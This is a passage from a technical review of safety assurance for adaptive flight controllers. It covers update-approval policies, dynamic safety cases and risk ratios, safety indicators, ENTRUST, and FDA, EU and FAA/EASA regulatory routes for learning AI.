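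The second simulation shows a weakness of comparing updates only with the original version. That version was poor, so software that had improved to about 80% could get much worse and still pass. A developer who claims only that an adaptive drone is no worse than a conventional one can accept this, because the claim remains true, but users may object if the drone loses its ability to fly with a damaged wing after an update. Comparing each update with the conventional controller and the best version so far would guard against both problems.

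The stricter policies were slower to approve real improvements. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity was 79.0% with Blind, 77.1% with Reset and 75.3% with BAC, though all three ended at about 80%.

BAC failed in a simulation where changing conditions altered which version was better. The proposals were worse on average than the version in use but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for software that had never changed. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. Relying on a stable ranking is a serious limitation for a flight controller, which may be meant to adapt to conditions that have just changed.

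Even with a budget that applies over a window of 15 rounds, bad approvals can accumulate over hundreds of rounds. If the window is unlimited, the budget is never restored, and the policy eventually approves almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and an automatic policy handle updates in between.

These policies also assume that an update waits for approval. A drone could do this by learning in a copy of its controller that does not fly the aircraft, then switching to the copy once it is approved. That would suit slow changes, such as compensating for a worn motor, but a drone that has just lost part of a wing cannot wait. Accidents are also much rarer than wrong diagnoses. A few hundred patients per round gave the simulated policies some useful evidence, but a few hundred flights would reveal almost nothing about a failure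 that happens once in 100,000 flights.

### Drift away from an approved level of risk

A safety case normally describes the system at the time of approval. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link the argument to data from operation, so that when a measurement contradicts a claim, they can see which part of the argument to revise. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, trace this idea to work they published with Ibrahim Habli in 2015. They point out that engineers can know which claim has failed without knowing how much more dangerous the system has become, and they present a method for estimating that change.

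Their main concern is practical drift, in which people gradually reduce a system's safety margins to get more out of it. They compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding. Nothing bad happens on most days, so nobody notices that the risk has risen above the level the regulator approved. Learning can also reduce the margins, without anyone deciding to, if flying closer to buildings earns a controller more reward.

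Denney and Pai illustrate the method with an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller keeps it near the centre line of the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent a fault from sending the aircraft off the side. One disengages the neural network when it is performing badly, and another is emergency braking. Engineers estimate how likely each barrier is to work and combine the estimates into a probability of leaving the runway, and the value at approval is the baseline.

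In the example, the barrier that disengages the network worked in 24 of 32 tests before approval, or 75%. The operator then lets the network stay engaged for longer when the aircraft strays, so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. Over the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by the original definition of failure. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition, because the measurements would show no change if the operator relaxed it too.

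Adding the ten operations to the 32 tests gives 30 successes in 42, so the barrier's estimated success rate falls to 71%. The estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured rises from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵.

The risk ratio, the new probability divided by the baseline, is 1.49 here, a rise of almost half. The risk still falls in the same "low" category on the five-by-five risk matrix that aviation engineers commonly use, and Denney and Pai accept that the change may be acceptably safe. If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the baseline, and exceeds the approved level, though there may have been no accident yet.

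Since the first change, aircraft clear the runway sooner and none has run off it, but the safety case contains a claim about the barrier that is now false, so its argument no longer holds. The operator could restore the original setting, or the developer could revise the argument and ask the regulator to accept the higher risk. Leaving the false claim in place is the worst choice, because the next person to relax a barrier will assume that this one still works as described.

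For a comparative claim, the risk ratio is much more useful than the risk category. A category can span a factor of ten or more, so an adaptive system could be several times as dangerous as its baseline and still fall in the same category. A ratio of 1.49 would fail a claim of "at least as safe" unless the developer had declared a margin that large.

The figures in the example are illustrative. The estimate for the barrier fell by less than four percentage points, but its standard deviation was about seven, so chance could easily explain the change. Denney and Pai's software currently carries only the average values through the calculation, though they plan to include the uncertainty.

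Pooling old and new data can also hide a real change. The barrier worked in only 60% of the operations after the operator relaxed it, but including the 32 earlier tests, which were done at a different setting, raised the estimate to 71%. The same problem arises with a controller that keeps learning, because its early data come from a version that has since changed.

The two updates also seem to conflict. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, but they count the runway markings as obscured only in the four failures. If the barrier was needed only on those four occasions, it failed every time, and the risk has risen by more than the ratio of 1.49.

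### Indicators and what to do when they fail

A safety performance indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a period over which to count. Aviation has long used such indicators, and researchers have more recently proposed them for checking the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. In the taxiing example, one indicator requires that the barrier fail no more than twice in ten operations. Denney and Pai want every measurable claim in the argument to have an indicator, and every indicator to be linked to the argument.

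Ten operations are too few for a reliable indicator. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail more than twice in about 47% of ten-operation periods. Each of those periods would set off a false alarm, and people soon learn to ignore an indicator that gives so many.

Counting a fairly common event over a longer period works better. Suppose the safety case for a drone claims that it leaves its flight corridor on at most one flight in 1,000. Over 10,000 flights, engineers would expect about ten exits. If they set the alarm at 20, a drone that met the claim would trigger it only about 0.3% of the time, while one that left the corridor three times as often would trigger it about 98% of the time. Counting crashes would reveal a change far more slowly. If the drone crashed once in 100,000 flights, tripling that rate would add only about 0.2 crashes over the same 10,000 flights.

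The indicator still has to lead to some action. Denney and Pai's software, AdvoCATE, displays an indicator in red when it misses its threshold, but they describe no rule for taking the aircraft out of service. Their calculation also takes place between missions, so protecting a drone from something it had learned ten minutes earlier would require a runtime monitor.

A developer should therefore decide how to respond to each alarm before the system enters service. Turning off learning prevents further damage but leaves the drone with whatever it has already learned. Restoring the last approved version removes the bad learning, and switching to the conventional controller removes the adaptive part. If the drones share what they learn, an alarm on one should probably stop the whole fleet from learning.

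### Evidence produced while the system runs

ENTRUST, a method for engineering self-adaptive software, updates the safety case much faster. Calinescu and colleagues presented it in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) as the first method to cover the whole process, from building the software to producing its safety case. It gathers evidence about the managing system's platform, functions and decisions to adapt.

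Engineers can collect the first two kinds of evidence before the system enters service. They set out the argument in goal structuring notation and leave gaps where the evidence depends on the configuration in use. When conditions change, the managing system uses a mathematical model to check the possible configurations against the requirements. It selects one that passes, and the results of the check fill the gaps in the argument, which updates the safety case.

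ENTRUST checks whether a model of the system meets its requirements under current conditions, rather than counting accidents or near misses. One of the test systems was an underwater vehicle that chooses its speed and which sensors to use. If a sensor's measurement rate changes and the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. This rule is clear, but it would not work for an aircraft, which would need a fallback that keeps it in the air.

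Calinescu and colleagues built trial versions of software for ocean monitoring and online finance, and found that the method could produce working adaptive systems, with safety cases, in both fields. This is good evidence that engineers can automate part of a safety case, but they did not test whether the resulting systems were as safe as conventional ones.

ENTRUST also assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct. For the underwater vehicle, that is reasonable as long as the model describes the damage or fault. An aircraft with a broken wing no longer matches the model that its designers checked, so the software might produce a complete and up-to-date argument that describes the undamaged aircraft. As with other Type III adaptation, the safety case is only as reliable as the check made during operation.

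Together, the two approaches would cover more than either does alone. ENTRUST can reject a configuration before the system uses it, while indicators like Denney and Pai's can show that configurations which passed the check are performing worse over many missions than the model predicted.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product. Since 2019, the FDA has turned its proposal for updating medical software into a formal route, the predetermined change control plan. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the agency issued draft guidance in April 2023 and first finalized it on 4 December 2024. The FDA issued another final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

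In a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again each time.

Whether the plan prevents bio-creep depends largely on its test method. If the method compares each version only with the one before, the device's performance could decline just as the simulated software's did under the Reset policy. American law prevents one form of creep between products. A company that seeks approval on the grounds that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare its device with the version of the existing device that was authorised before any changes under that device's plan.

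A change control plan can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make, so it could in principle allow a device that learns in use. But the company has to describe the changes beforehand, which is much easier for software that adjusts one threshold within a fixed range than for software that might learn almost anything. A company can also use a plan simply to release a retrained, locked version every few months, so having a plan doesn't prove that a device learns in use.

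The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. A provider must normally have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. For example, a drone that wrongly learned early on to avoid one district would collect no data there that could correct the error.

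The Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law. EASA has drafted its own requirements in response to the part of the Act that sets standards for high-risk systems. That part includes the rule on feedback loops but not the one on predetermined changes, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot assume that the rule on predetermined changes will apply to a learning flight controller.

Both routes suit adaptation within limits that engineers have already studied. In the terms of RC1, the York comparative claim, they could cover a controller that fine-tunes its settings in the normal region. They fit the third subgoal poorly, because nobody can describe in advance how a controller should respond to unforeseen damage.

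### Learned and learning AI in aviation

In a 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues distinguished full from partial adaptation. The agency's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, makes a simpler distinction between "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, and "learning AI", which keeps changing.

The FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although developers will need new methods to comply with them. A manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain the system and release a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance, which the FAA acknowledges limits how often a manufacturer can update. Bio-creep can occur over a series of such versions, so the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters even for systems that never learn in flight.

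Learning AI needs a different approach because nobody can assess every version. The FAA concludes that the safety argument would have to address the learning itself, and that new regulations might be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. It gives this work a lower priority. In 2024 it expected methods for highly critical learned systems in perhaps three to five years, but expected research on learning systems to remain at its earliest stage for more than three years.

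The FAA also planned to publish papers on particular uses of machine learning by early 2026. On 28 September 2026, its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, but that page does not cover policies already in force.

ED-324, the draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, excludes learning in operation. EUROCAE is writing it with SAE International, an engineering standards body, which calls it ARP6983. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe this exclusion as a way to limit risk. The first edition also covers only functions up to level C, the middle of the five levels of criticality. Once in service, a trained model is treated as ordinary software, for which qualification is pass or fail.

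The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE has since moved the publication target from June to December 2026. A second edition will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March, and that the agency had not yet responded as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

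Guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself permit a system to learn in flight, because engineers can train a controller by trial and reward in a simulator and then freeze it. Such a controller would be learned AI in the FAA's terms. The global rules for automated driving similarly do not let a vehicle rely on real-time learning.

As of late 2026, civil aviation therefore has no established method for approving a controller that keeps learning in flight. Neither the ARP6983/ED-324 standard nor EASA's proposed rules are in force, so no product can have been approved under them, and the standard would exclude such a controller anyway. The FAA's example of machine learning in current aircraft standards is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose developers used machine learning to build its risk models beforehand. Some military aircraft had self-adjusting flight controls by 1970,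 but these civil rules did not apply to them.

A developer can still apply to the FAA with an individual project, and small drones are probably the best place to start because the FAA wants to gain experience with lower-risk aircraft first. It suggests that level D, the second lowest, may be enough for a small drone's systems even if their failure could cause a loss of control. The drones the York researchers had in mind might therefore face much less demanding requirements than an airliner, although the developer would still have to show that the learning was safe.

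Putting the adaptive controller under a monitor with a conventional fallback would help, but the FAA asks why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A developer could answer that the adaptive controller saves fuel or flies more smoothly in ordinary conditions. If the developer instead argues that the adaptive controller can survive damage that the backup cannot, they need separate evidence that the adaptive controller is safe in those conditions.
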